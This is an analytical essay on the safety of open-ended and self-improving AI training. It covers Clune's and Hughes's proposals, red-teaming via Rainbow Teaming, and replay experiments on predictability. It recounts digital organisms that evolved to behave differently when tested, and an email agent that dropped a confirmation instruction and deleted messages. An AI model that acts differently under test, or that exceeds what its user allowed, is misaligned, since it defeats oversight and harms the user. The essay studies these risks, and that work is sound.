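Clune says that researchers have less control over an AI-generating algorithm than over a machine they build piece by piece, so its products are less likely to share our values. The settings most likely to succeed may also be the most dangerous. If a researcher imitates evolution by making agents compete to survive, violence, jealousy and deception may spread because they help agents win. The researcher might not intend this or even notice that the incentives encourage it. If competition is the faster method, or if people think it is, some organizations will have a reason to use it anyway.

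Clune's largest concern is a sudden jump, in which someone combines the right ingredients with enough computation and sets off a runaway process, although the same amount of computation had previously done nothing interesting. The scientist might realize only afterwards that the ingredients were the right ones. Clune considered this unlikely any time soon and expected plenty of warning signs. By contrast, he thought that training a computer to recognize images, play Go or generate text would never suddenly produce a sentient being, whatever the amount of computation. That contrast has become less reassuring, because broad abilities can evidently come from a method that people did not think of as open-ended. There is no agreed test for sentience, but Hughes and colleagues credit the recent surge in general capabilities mainly to models trained on internet data, many of which generate text.

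Clune also expects the resulting AI to be a very large black box. He adds that the networks of 2019 were already very hard to understand, so an even more obscure one might make little practical difference. For safety, he thinks people need to understand powerful AI at about the time they create it, because a good explanation several years later could come too late.

Animals suffered on an immense scale as evolution produced human intelligence, and a simulated version of evolution might make its agents suffer too, if artificial agents can feel anything. The manual path does not raise this worry. Clune asks whether researchers should ban such algorithms or weigh the suffering against the benefits, and leaves the question open.

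He recommends research on the safety of AI-generating algorithms, carried out partly by the people who build them and in constant contact with safety researchers. This advice is about how researchers should work, and his descriptions of the three pillars include no safeguards, so in 2019 putting safety inside the design was still an intention.

### What each pillar takes out of the designer's hands

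The pillars differ in how much they would cost an assessor who wants to know whether an agent is safe.

| | Hand-designed training | AI-generating algorithm | Cost in assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers choose the network's layout | A search finds the layout | Inspection tools may not work on the new layout |
| Learning algorithm | Engineers write the update rule and can switch it off | The agent acquires its own way of learning | Testing the agent today may not show what it will learn tomorrow |
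| Environments | Engineers choose the tasks and the rewards | A generator produces both | Nobody can say in advance what the agent practiced or what it was rewarded for |

The more freedom a search has over a network's architecture, the harder the result is to inspect. Clune expects that researchers may still supply the "materials", such as the types of artificial neuron. If the search only rearranges familiar parts, an inspector has to work out how they connect but already knows what each one does. Clune also wants searches to find modular and hierarchical layouts, because animal brains have them, and a network with separate modules might be easier to inspect. Hand-designed networks also offer less assurance than the table might suggest, because engineers know every layer of a modern language model and still can't tell from the layers what the model will do.

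Clune describes two families of learned learning algorithms, which raise different problems. In the first, training finds good starting parameters for a network, and an ordinary rule such as gradient descent then adapts them to each new task. The designer knows this rule and can stop it. In the second, training produces a network that learns through changes in its internal state, as AdA does through its memory. Nobody wrote its learning rule. An engineer can erase the memory, but this also erases anything useful the agent has learned while working.

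This affects what we can learn from a test. Suppose an agent passes 500 two-minute tests, each starting with an empty memory. A customer then runs it for a week without clearing its memory. Each test covered the equivalent of the first 0.02% of that week. Hand-designed training doesn't entirely avoid this problem, since a language model also changes its behavior in response to the text it has just read.

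The most serious loss is the ability to understand the training environments. Clune and his collaborators built Generative Teaching Networks, which create training data for another network, the student. In one experiment, the student learned to recognize real handwritten digits from generated images that people could not recognize, and it learned four times faster than from real ones. A complete record of the training data may therefore not let an inspector understand what the data taught. POET's records are much easier to interpret, because anyone can look at a course full of stumps and guess that it teaches jumping.

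The third pillar also automates the choice of reward. If a generator invents the reward for each environment, the designer no longer even knows what each agent is being trained to achieve. POET and XLand stop well short of this, since people still control the kind of goal an agent can receive.

If the architecture, the learning rule and the environments all changed together during a run, behavior would be even harder to trace. Wang and colleagues could isolate the effect of transfers in POET because the network and the training method stayed the same, a kind of clean comparison that researchers would lose if all three changed.

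### Whether superhuman AI has to be open-ended

Clune argued that an open-ended process might reach general AI first. Hughes and colleagues make the stronger claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence, meaning a system that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must itself be open-ended. They reason that human societies accumulate knowledge through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses people must be able to invent as well.

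Hughes and colleagues doubt that a model could learn this ability from a fixed dataset. The data would have to show how discoveries happen, and people seldom record that process neatly or completely. They think it would be quicker to build a system that works as scientists do, by forming hypotheses, testing them and learning from the results.

The argument depends on which tasks the word "superhuman" covers. A system could outperform every person at a long, fixed list of tasks, such as translation and medical diagnosis, without inventing anything. If the list includes original research, the conclusion is nearly true by definition. That leaves one claim that could turn out to be false, which is that no practical collection of existing records would provide enough data.

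Hughes and colleagues also change Clune's starting point. His algorithm was to begin from scratch, though he thought real-world data might speed it up. They want to begin with models trained on large amounts of human data and use them to guide the search towards things that matter to people. This makes an incomprehensibly alien intelligence less likely, but it offers less protection against harm, because weapons also matter to people.

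### Safety as a minimum specification

Hughes and colleagues treat solving the safety problems as "minimum specifications" that an open-ended system must meet before it is worth building. They go through the ways knowledge passes between people and AI and look for what could go wrong in each.

An AI system may create something that has both good and dangerous uses, and the danger is greater if the system can act on its discovery immediately. Hughes and colleagues suggest adapting reinforcement learning methods that limit an agent's side effects while it explores. People also need to understand what the system creates. Interpreting its behavior after the fact could take a great deal of work in each new field, so the researchers prefer systems designed to explain themselves or to teach their users. Finally, people need a way to guide the system, which is hard because it often has no well-defined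 objective to adjust. Nobody yet knows how to steer it effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

Proponents of this view argue that the ability to direct an open-ended system would protect the public and also have commercial value. Without direction, the system might spend its time on obscure theorems or proteins that are of no use to its owners.

Hughes and colleagues also raise concerns about society as a whole. Governments would have to respond quickly to unexpected inventions, without waiting so long for information that a harmful one becomes entrenched. Two systems that are each open-ended alone might also interact in a way that stops both from making further progress. Since people can't foresee every such problem, Hughes and colleagues want people and AI together to become better at handling failures as they occur. That is a reasonable plan for failures that people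 can recover from, but it would not help if the first failure were catastrophic.

### Whether learnability makes a system safe

Hughes and colleagues do not count a system as open-ended for people who can no longer understand it. This definition does not make an open-ended system automatically safe, because the system can keep running after its engineers stop understanding it. It would then be unsafe, though its engineers could no longer call it open-ended.

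The definition's learnability condition is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose an observer who has studied t artifacts has a loss of T + 1/t when predicting artifact number T. The loss rises as T rises, so the system is novel, and it falls as t rises, so the system is learnable. An observer who has studied only the first artifact has a loss of 1,001 on artifact 1,000, while one who has studied all 999 earlier artifacts has a loss of about 1,000.001. The system counts as open-ended even though studying 998 more artifacts barely improves the prediction, so the definition doesn't exclude every case in which oversight fails.

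People can also learn a great deal from something dangerous. If a system discovers a new nerve agent and explains clearly how to make it, the explanation makes the discovery both more learnable and more dangerous.

A more practical version of the claim, that developers will want understandable systems because nobody can use the others, holds only in some cases. It is true of a proof that mathematicians want to build on, or of an agent whose users must check its work. But people can often benefit from things they don't understand. The images made by Generative Teaching Networks were useful for training the student network even though people couldn't make sense of them. A company might be just as happy with a trading strategy that made money for reasons nobody knew. In such cases developers would have no commercial reason to insist on understanding.

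The definition would be more useful for safety as a monitoring rule. Developers could regularly ask people to predict the behavior of new checkpoints, and pause the run if studying the agent no longer improved their predictions by some minimum amount. Developers would have to choose carefully what people predict, because someone who predicted only an XLand agent's scores might miss a change in how it treats its partners. Hughes and colleagues name research directions for oversight but do not specify a minimum amount of learning or a point at which a developer must stop.

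### From a proposal to a company

Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, who worked with Hughes on that definition, have since co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to build self-improving AI. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company plans to start with AI that improves AI and then extend the approach to other sciences. Researchers have already built parts of what Clune proposed, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program.

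The Decoder also reports that Rocktäschel draws on the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up. The company wants to break through the barrier by automating the scientific method. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper, according to which the system is worth building only if people keep learning from it. The two would be compatible if the system also condensed its discoveries into something people could absorb. If it kept making discoveries that people could not learn from, it would be the unsafe case that Hughes and colleagues described.

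Clune gives three reasons in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and create great abundance, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He thinks people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so he should help make it safe. He also wants to use open-ended methods for safety, for instance to search automatically for the failures and surprising abilities of advanced models.

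The premise that somebody else would do it is not enough to support the second reason. Another well-funded company might bring more careful people into the field but also push its competitors to move faster, and the net effect on safety could be good or bad. In 2019 Clune defended publishing his proposal partly by arguing that society would pursue the fastest path to AI anyway. Starting a company contributes more directly to that pursuit than publishing a proposal does.

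Whether something is inevitable can also depend on whether people believe it is. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes, and analyzes whether to start when another party faces the same choice. As a made-up example, suppose each of two laboratories values the outcome at 4 if both wait, 3 if it starts alone, 1 if both start, and 0 if only its rival starts. If a laboratory thinks its rival will start with probability p, waiting has an expected value of 4 − 4p and starting has an expected value of 3 − 2p, so starting is better once p is above one half. If both laboratories think p is that high, both will start, although each would prefer that both wait. Each public statement that the technology is inevitable would make this more likely. If starting alone were worth 5, each laboratory would start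 regardless of p, and Clune's premise would be much stronger.

Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that Clune puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Schlak also interviewed Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI. Yang thinks the process still depends on people because they choose which part of the code to improve and AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. If he is right, people can still check the process at those points, but developers have a strong incentive to remove these checks.

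Companies on the manual path are also automating their research, which blurs Clune's distinction. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had previously made in two, and that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't easily check the estimates.

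In an interview for Machine Learning Street Talk's *Agent AI Needs Darwin* (2025), Clune called for regulation of the most advanced models and for international cooperation. He says his own company will prioritize safety and alignment and expand that work as the technology becomes more powerful, but he names no result that would make the company stop. Richard Socher, the company's chief executive, said in a press release from Amazon, its cloud provider, that the company's advantage would compound as its research loops ran autonomously. Schlak found the founders guarded about their methods, so outsiders can't yet tell to what extent people still choose the architectures, learning rules and rewards.

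## The views that the problem is ordinary or that varied training is the cure

People who warn about open-ended training and people who want to pursue it anyway both assume that it is different enough to need its own safety work. There are three reasons to doubt this: existing systems may stop producing anything new before they become dangerous, the hazards may be ones already familiar from machine learning, or training on many varied tasks may make agents safer than training on a few.

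### Whether existing systems run dry

Hughes and colleagues attribute the month-long limit on AdA's novelty to the limited richness of its task space and the size of its network. They think AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times the computation. They also expect POET to stop being open-ended once its agents can solve every possible terrain, a sound prediction based on the cap in POET's design.

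For AdA, Hughes and colleagues rely on results in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, which are less clear. The main single-agent run took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU processors. The first week went to training a smaller teacher network, and the other four to training AdA, which began by imitating the teacher. The Adaptive Agents Team wrote that AdA still "had not reached convergence", which they took as a sign of the benefits of open-ended learning. In separate runs that compared networks of different sizes, gains had slowed at every size, though the team had not trained these to convergence either. The slowing could be the start of a plateau. But the main run itself lasted roughly a month, so the published results don't show whether AdA had stopped improving or its training had simply been ended.

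Test scores are also an indirect measure of novelty, which Hughes and colleagues define by how badly an observer predicts later checkpoints. The AdA team measured the agent's reward as a fraction of what a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks could earn. An agent might surprise an observer by changing how it plays while its score stays the same, or its score might rise predictably. Four people, including Hughes, worked on both papers, so they may know more about AdA's training than the team published.

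AdA can't have run out of tasks. The pool held 25 billion, and the main run lasted 100 billion steps. Under the team's listed settings, AdA spent 30 trials of at least 75 steps on each task it trained on, so it trained on at most about 44 million tasks, or less than 0.2% of the pool. If the pool did limit AdA, it was because the tasks were too similar. Every goal in this version of XLand is a single relation, or its negation, between two things, and the objects come in four shapes and three colors.

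The team's own experiments support this explanation. They compared two pools with the same number of tasks, one with varied terrain and the other with a single empty room where only the starting positions differed. In the empty room, networks with more than 42 million parameters in their main component did worse than smaller ones. With varied terrain, performance kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size in that comparison. The networks in the two groups learned from different teachers, which may explain some of the difference.

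A plateau depends on the particular task space and network, and engineers can enlarge both. Hughes and colleagues suggest using the internet as a training environment because it keeps growing. Despite the plateau, they expect open-ended systems to add risks beyond those of today's foundation models (large models trained on broad collections of data). A plateau in one system gives little reassurance about a successor that trains on live websites, because the successor could do harm well before it stopped producing anything new.

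### Familiar problems under a new name

One view is that the safety problems of open-ended training are ordinary, because designers of all kinds of machine learning systems have to deal with reward gaming, surprising behavior and distribution shift, in which a system meets situations unlike those in its training. Hughes and colleagues give this view some support. They describe open-ended search as a very aggressive form of exploration, so they hope to reuse safety methods from reinforcement learning. They also warn of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Researchers had already studied this problem in ordinary reinforcement learning.

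One way to test the view is to take each alleged problem and imagine the same agent training on a fixed list of tasks.

| Alleged problem | Does it arise with fixed tasks? | What open-ended training may add |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gaming | Yes. The vacuum cleaner that punctures its own bag has only one task. | A generator may write thousands of rewards that nobody reads. |
| Unintended goals | Yes. An agent can learn a proxy goal from a single task. | Each new task may favor a different proxy goal. |
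| Distribution shift | Yes. Any agent can meet something new after training. | The tasks also shift during training. |
| Surprising behavior | Yes. AlphaGo only ever played Go. | The surprises may be of more kinds. |
| Approval that goes out of date | Yes, whenever a developer updates an approved model. | The agent may change without anyone deciding to update it. |
| Poor traceability | Partly. Large training runs are hard to repeat. | The record has to include every generated task. |
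| High cost and uncertain returns | Yes. | Little, apart from the lack of a natural stopping point. |
| Social disruption | Yes, with any fast-moving technology. | Discoveries may come faster and from less expected directions. |

Some of Sheth and colleagues' examples in *Position* fit the ordinary view better than their own. In one, a user had told OpenClaw, an AI agent managing their real email inbox, to ask for confirmation before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. The user could not stop it remotely. None of this requires open-ended training, since any agent that works long enough to overflow its memory could lose an instruction in the same way. Their example of high cost is FunSearch, which took about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into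 bins. But bin packing has an exact score, so this was a search with a clear objective.

Sheth and colleagues reply that AI systems lie on a continuum from static to fully open-ended, and that partly adaptive systems have weaker forms of the same risks. The reply is reasonable, but it makes their claim that the risks differ in kind harder to defend.

Their point about small differences growing into large ones also needs some qualification. The Adaptive Agents Team used a single random seed for many of its experiments because results varied little between seeds. Overall scores from AdA's training were therefore repeatable even though the choice of tasks depended on the agent, but agents with similar scores may still have different habits.

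Three differences remain after this comparison, though none of them applies to every open-ended system.

The most practical problem is that an assessor may have no fixed distribution of tasks to test on. If an agent will only face tasks from a known distribution, and it passes 1,000 tasks picked at random from it, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such tasks. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The Adaptive Agents Team could do this kind of test because they generated AdA's task pool beforehand and drew 1,000 held-out tasks from the same distribution. Nobody could have sampled POET's future courses this way, because those depend on which courses its agents solve.

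Another difference is that some tasks have no goal stated by a person. This is not true of XLand, but Hughes and colleagues also discuss agents that set their own goals and systems in which a language model supplies the rewards. If nobody has said what an agent should do on a task, it's hard to check whether the agent learned the right thing from it.

Finally, the agent's weaknesses can affect what it practices. In the runs that compared network sizes, the Adaptive Agents Team used no-op filtering, with ten attempts at each candidate task. One condition for training on a task was that AdA's highest and lowest scores differed by at least 1% of the trial's length, so AdA never trained on a task if it scored zero on all ten attempts. This makes sense if the task is impossible, but the filter also rejects solvable tasks on which AdA scores zero because of a blind spot.

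The main run used prioritised level replay, which has a similar weakness. This method ranked tasks by the error in AdA's predictions of future reward, so a task on which AdA predicted no reward and received none would rank near the bottom.

If the task list were fixed, a task that the agent always failed would stay on it, and the failure would show up in the results. An adaptive generator can instead leave out tasks because the agent fails them, which removes practice that might have fixed the weakness. The effect need not be permanent, because the generator keeps drawing new tasks, and AdA may do better on similar ones after it has improved elsewhere. Ordinary training has a mild version of this feedback, since developers periodically retrain language models on data that includes the models' own interactions with people.

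### Variety as the cure

The most optimistic view is that open-ended training remedies the problems of directed training, because an agent that has practiced on billions of different tasks should cope better with unfamiliar situations. The Adaptive Agents Team found some evidence for this when they trained identical networks on either 200 million or 25 billion tasks. Networks trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks, especially at the 20th percentile, which reflects the tasks on which the agent does relatively badly. The team tried two network sizes, and the larger network gained more from the extra tasks.

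These held-out tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks. The limits of variety were easier to see in 30 single-agent tasks that the team wrote by hand. In one, the player must bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either object destroys it, so the solution is to push them with a third object. Human players could do this, but AdA could not. The team explains that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. A generator can therefore produce billions of tasks and still leave out a kind that matters after deployment.

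Varied training would also make an agent with a harmful goal more dangerous if it made the agent competent everywhere. Whether generators that search for high regret can also correct the agent's goal is a separate question.

#### Searching for a model's failures

Open-ended search may be useful for safety even if nobody trains agents with it. Sheth and colleagues cite Rainbow Teaming (2024) for this view. Rainbow Teaming is an open-ended method for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It generates varied prompts that make a language model misbehave. According to Hughes and colleagues, it combines an evolutionary algorithm with language models that write new variations and judge their quality and diversity.

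This is a quality-diversity search, the same family of methods that POET uses for its environments. It keeps an archive with a separate place for each type of attack, whereas a search for the single most effective attack would tend to find many versions of one trick. Suppose, for example, that there are ten kinds of harm and ten styles of wording, so the archive has 100 places. The search copies a prompt from one place and has a language model rewrite it for another. It then sends both the new prompt and the prompt already in that place to the model under test, and keeps whichever one a judge decides got the worse response. A prompt that works poorly in one style may be a good starting point for another, much as with transfers in POET. The developer ends up with as many as 100 different attacks and can train the model to resist them.

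Joel Lehman helped write the 2020 warning about open-ended search, and Sheth and colleagues cite him, among others, for the benefits of such methods. The two views are compatible. Sheth and colleagues accept the benefits but argue that the mechanisms behind them can also produce failures that are harder to predict as systems develop beyond the conditions that people have evaluated.

Rainbow Teaming produces text that people can read, store or delete, and it attacks a model that doesn't change during the search. Open-ended agent training produces agents, which may act on their own. Rainbow Teaming's success is therefore weak evidence that open-ended agent training is safe. Rainbow Teaming can also miss kinds of harm that its judge doesn't recognize, because the judge won't prefer prompts that cause them.

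Sheth and colleagues want to extend red-teaming from fixed models to the whole open-ended process. For example, testers could build environments that encourage a run to produce unsafe artifacts, then watch how the run develops.

#### Whether cooperation emerges by itself

Sheth and colleagues also discuss the view that groups of AI agents may become cooperative without anyone imposing rules on them. They cite Lai and colleagues (2024) on self-regulation in evolving AI collectives and Riedl (2025) on coordination among language models. On this view, an open-ended process could produce stable arrangements that benefit everyone.

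The Adaptive Agents Team trained one version of AdA on an equal mixture of one-player and two-player tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, two copies of this agent learned within a few trials to divide the work and coordinate their movements. On 216 two-player tasks that one player could solve alone, a pair of AdAs did much better than AdA with a partner that acted at random. Part of this gap could be because a random partner gets in the way, for instance by using up an object that the task requires.

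The team says that nothing in training specifically encouraged the division of labor, apart from the cooperative reward. This is a large exception, because the generator copied the first player's goal to the second player. The agents had to work out how to help each other, but they never had a reason not to. The result is weak evidence about how agents with conflicting goals would behave, and agents that cooperate may still share a harmful goal.

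Sheth and colleagues similarly reply that coordination is not evidence of reliable self-regulation or safety. Good behavior in a controlled experiment may not last through a long run with few constraints, and a group can amplify a failure as well as correct it.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. Can people predict what an open-ended run will produce, at least in the respects that matter for safety?
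2. Do agents trained on varied tasks learn the goal that their designers intended, or a proxy goal that happened to fit those tasks?
3. Can testers keep up with a system that keeps producing new tasks and new abilities?
4. Can designers constrain an open-ended search for the sake of safety without preventing the discoveries that made it worth running?
5. Do agents that rewrite themselves keep the safeguards that people gave them?

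## Whether the outcome of an open-ended run can be predicted

An observer of an open-ended run might try to predict the agent's average skill, which skills it will learn, or when each will appear, and one of these can be predictable when another isn't. Suppose two agents each pass 70 of 100 test tasks. They may have failed the same 30 tasks or entirely different ones, in which case their results differ on 60 tasks. The average is the same either way, and it doesn't show whether either agent has learned to open locked doors.

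The most direct way to find out how predictable a process is is to run it again. In 1989 the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed this for life on Earth, in a thought experiment he called replaying life's tape. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve a second time, and regretted that nobody could run the experiment. Biologists and programmers have since run small-scale versions of it many times.

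### Replays with bacteria

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. In most of the studies, several identical populations evolved side by side under the same conditions. The populations usually ended up with similar fitness, a measure of how well they reproduce in those conditions. They differed more in their other traits, and more still in their genes.

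Lenski started the best-known of these experiments in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from a single cell. They live on a small supply of glucose. Every day the researchers move a hundredth of each population to fresh liquid, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample that they can later revive. After more than 65,000 generations, all twelve populations had larger cells and much higher fitness than their ancestor, and many of the same genes had changed. Anyone who had measured one population's fitness could have guessed the fitness of most of the others fairly well. The guess would have been worse for growth on other foods, because populations that did equally well on glucose varied considerably on those.

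One skill did not follow this pattern. The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to grow on citrate and became several times larger. None of the other eleven had done so by the time of the review, although the ability is very useful in that liquid. By generation 30,000, the twelve populations had gone through a combined 360,000 generations without a single case.

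The ability might have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations might have prepared this population for the change. To find out, Blount and his collaborators revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability returned only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later, so something in the population had changed by then.

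Later work explained why the timing mattered. In the original ancestor, the ability to eat citrate would have been a slight advantage, but bacteria that had become better at using glucose would have outcompeted the citrate eaters. As the population adapted to glucose, the ability became a disadvantage. Further mutations, some of them apparently adaptations to a by-product of glucose, made it slightly useful again. By then, large improvements were no longer sweeping through the population, so the citrate eaters survived long enough to get better at using citrate. The ability therefore depended on a sequence of changes that had nothing to do with citrate when they occurred.

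Blount and colleagues also describe experiments in which selection erased the effects of history. In one, researchers took bacteria from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations and moved them to a liquid containing maltose, another sugar. Their fitness varied greatly at first but converged within 1,000 generations. In other experiments, history still mattered. In one, a lineage drove out a fitter competitor because it was more likely to acquire large improvements later. If something similar happens in agent training, the best agent at a given checkpoint may not be the one whose descendants will do best.

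Outside the laboratory, too, individual mutations are unpredictable, but similar traits in different groups of organisms have often come from independent mutations in the same genes (Orgogozo 2015, *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*).

### Replays with computer programs

Digital organisms are programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for computer time or memory. They are closer to open-ended agent training than bacteria are, and researchers can repeat a run while changing only the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of "random" events.

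In *Replaying the Tape* (1998), Taylor and Hallam ran Cosmos, a system of self-copying programs, 19 times. Each run started with the same programs and lasted 300,000 time steps. They compared every pair of runs at ten points in time on twelve measures, including population size, program length and how long a program took to copy itself. Some measures differed significantly between runs, but their changes from one point to the next did not. Taylor and Hallam concluded that all the runs behaved in generally the same way, and that small differences added up to different outcomes.

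If 19 people each toss a coin 100 times, stepping left for heads and right for tails, they all follow the same rule and their steps look alike. But they will end up at different places, typically about ten steps from where they started. An observer who knows the rule can predict the spread of final positions but not where any one person will finish.

The result has two weaknesses as evidence about modern agents. Each run was sampled at ten points, which gives only nine changes per run, so the test could have missed moderate differences in how the runs developed. The programs also never evolved the ability to communicate, so they had few ways to affect each other. More interaction might have made the runs diverge further.

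Taylor and Hallam recommended at least nine runs with different seeds to be confident of seeing a variety of results. Nine runs are too few to rule out a rare skill. If a skill appears in one run out of twelve, as growth on citrate did, the chance that it appears in none of nine runs is (11/12)⁹, or about 46%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require 35 runs.

In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami studied digital organisms moved to a new environment. The organisms adapted quickly, but their history still had a significant effect on their fitness. This effect was larger when the new environment was similar to the old one than when it was very different. A lineage's past may therefore be a better guide to how it will do on slightly changed tasks than on radically new ones.

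Lenski and his colleagues used a digital system called Avida to study the evolution of a logical function that tests whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the function evolved in about half of the replicate populations. Each successful population reached it in a different way, using between 17 and 43 program instructions. Several populations went through harmful mutations, and in two cases a mutation halved their fitness. Anyone who assumed that every step towards a skill must be an improvement would have ruled out those routes.

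### Skills that surprised the researchers

The paper on digital evolution collects 32 anecdotes from people who had watched their programs do something unexpected. The organizers chose these from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection shows that surprises happen but not how often. The anecdotes are most useful where someone later worked out what caused the behavior.

Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with frequent mutations, without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, put the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level at first, then rose. The test environment always gave organisms the same inputs, and some had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They passed the test and went back to copying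 quickly afterward.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform tasks only some of the time when those tasks sped up their copying. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, half of its copies would reproduce faster. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each family line and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

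Ofria could perhaps have predicted the direction of this change, because his rule favored any organism that seemed slow in the test and was fast outside it. It would have been much harder to predict how the organisms would come to appear slow only in the test. An observer who knows the selection pressure can predict what a process will tend to increase without knowing which skill will increase it.

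Researchers searched for a large collection of ways a six-legged robot could walk, so that it could adapt if it broke a leg. The search kept the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The researchers thought one combination would be impossible, because it required all six feet to touch the ground 0% of the time. The search found a solution in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The researchers had listed this combination themselves, but failed to predict that any gait could achieve it.

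Researchers can sometimes explain why one skill appears instead of another. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. A well-known design steers the robot by making each wheel respond to the light sensor on the opposite side, but many of the evolved robots instead spun their way to the light in loops. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible settings made a robot spin, while the well-known design required the settings to be delicately balanced.

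One possible way to predict the outcome is to estimate how often randomly chosen settings produce each behavior. If 30% of random settings make a robot spin and 0.1% produce the textbook behavior, random variation will produce spinning 300 times as often, so spinning is the better guess if both behaviors earn about the same reward. Researchers can estimate these percentages for a robot with two sensors and two wheels, but it would be much harder for a network with millions of parameters, where almost all random settings do nothing useful.

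Agents that train against each other can also create new problems for each other. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek study, two teams trained in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps, and their reward depended on whether the seekers could see the hiders. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to climb over with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand. The seekers then learned to move a box across the floor while standing on it, which the researchers had not expected.

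Researchers have also both overestimated and underestimated how long results would take. Tom Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra, an early world of self-copying programs, before anything interesting happened. According to Lehman and colleagues, the first run that didn't crash produced parasites that used other programs' code to copy themselves, as well as programs with defenses against those parasites. In another experiment, evolving a controller for a robot arm took five times as long as usual. The arm's main motor turned out to be disabled, and the controller had learned to turn the whole robot by whipping the arm's elbow around.

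### Forking a run

Ecoffet and colleagues propose restarting a search several times from the same point, which would show how predictable the search is. Researchers would run it for a fixed time, continue several copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge. Blount's work with frozen bacteria suggests also making copies at several moments in the run to see when a particular outcome becomes likely.

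Predicting the outcome of an open-ended run by running a copy of it requires copying the whole system, including the agents, the tasks and any record that affects which tasks come next. For POET, this would mean saving all the current pairs of agents and environments, along with the past environments it uses to measure novelty. If agents train on live websites, an exact copy is impossible because nobody can reset those sites to an earlier state.

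In this invented example, an agent trains on generated levels with walls and movable ramps. At round 900, it starts pushing ramps against walls and climbing over, and its developers want to know whether this was bound to happen. They had saved the whole system at rounds 0, 200, 400, 600 and 800. They make 20 copies of each save, give each copy a new seed and train it for another 1,000 rounds. The table shows how many copies learn to climb in three possible cases.

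| Copied at round | Convergence | Path dependence | Rare accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 200 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 400 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 600 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 800 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Under convergence, nearly every copy learns to climb from any starting point, so the developers can expect the skill in any similar run. Under path dependence, the skill is unlikely until something changes between rounds 400 and 600, and likely afterward. The developers can compare the two saved systems to look for what changed. Perhaps the agent had learned to push boxes out of its way, which made it easier to learn to push ramps. In the last column, 7 of the 100 copies learn to climb and the starting point makes no difference, so the original run was lucky. The citrate replays matched the path-dependent pattern.

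Suppose every copy in the table finishes with an average score between 68 and 72. Developers who compared only the averages would think all three systems were equally predictable. Even when a skill is nearly certain to appear, its timing may vary. Among the 19 converging copies that start from round 0, climbing might appear as early as round 300 or as late as round 950.

A digital experiment produced something like the second pattern, and researchers could identify the mechanism. In a system called Aevol, organisms evolved to release a substance that helped their neighbors. The researchers then raised the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations quickly lost the ability, but some kept it consistently when the researchers repeated this stage many times from the same starting population. In those populations, the genes for the substance often overlapped with genes the organisms needed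 to survive, so a mutation that removed one would usually damage the other. The outcome could be predicted from the state of the population, but only by someone who knew to check for this overlap.

The main practical obstacle to forking is the amount of computation it needs. The invented experiment, with 100 copies that each train for 1,000 rounds, needs about 100 times as much computation as the original run. On the same hardware, 100 consecutive runs as long as AdA's five-week one would take nearly ten years. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying small, low-stakes systems that resemble the more powerful ones to come. Small systems would need far less computation, but nobody can be sure that they will be as sensitive to chance as large ones.

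When Ecoffet and colleagues made the proposal in 2020, they knew of early work on chance in evolutionary algorithms, including experiments by Taylor and Hallam and by Wagenaar and Adami, but said that none of it had addressed safety or the newer open-ended methods. AdA was trained with one of those newer methods, and the results differed little between seeds, but this evidence covers only its overall scores.

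### Which predictions the evidence supports

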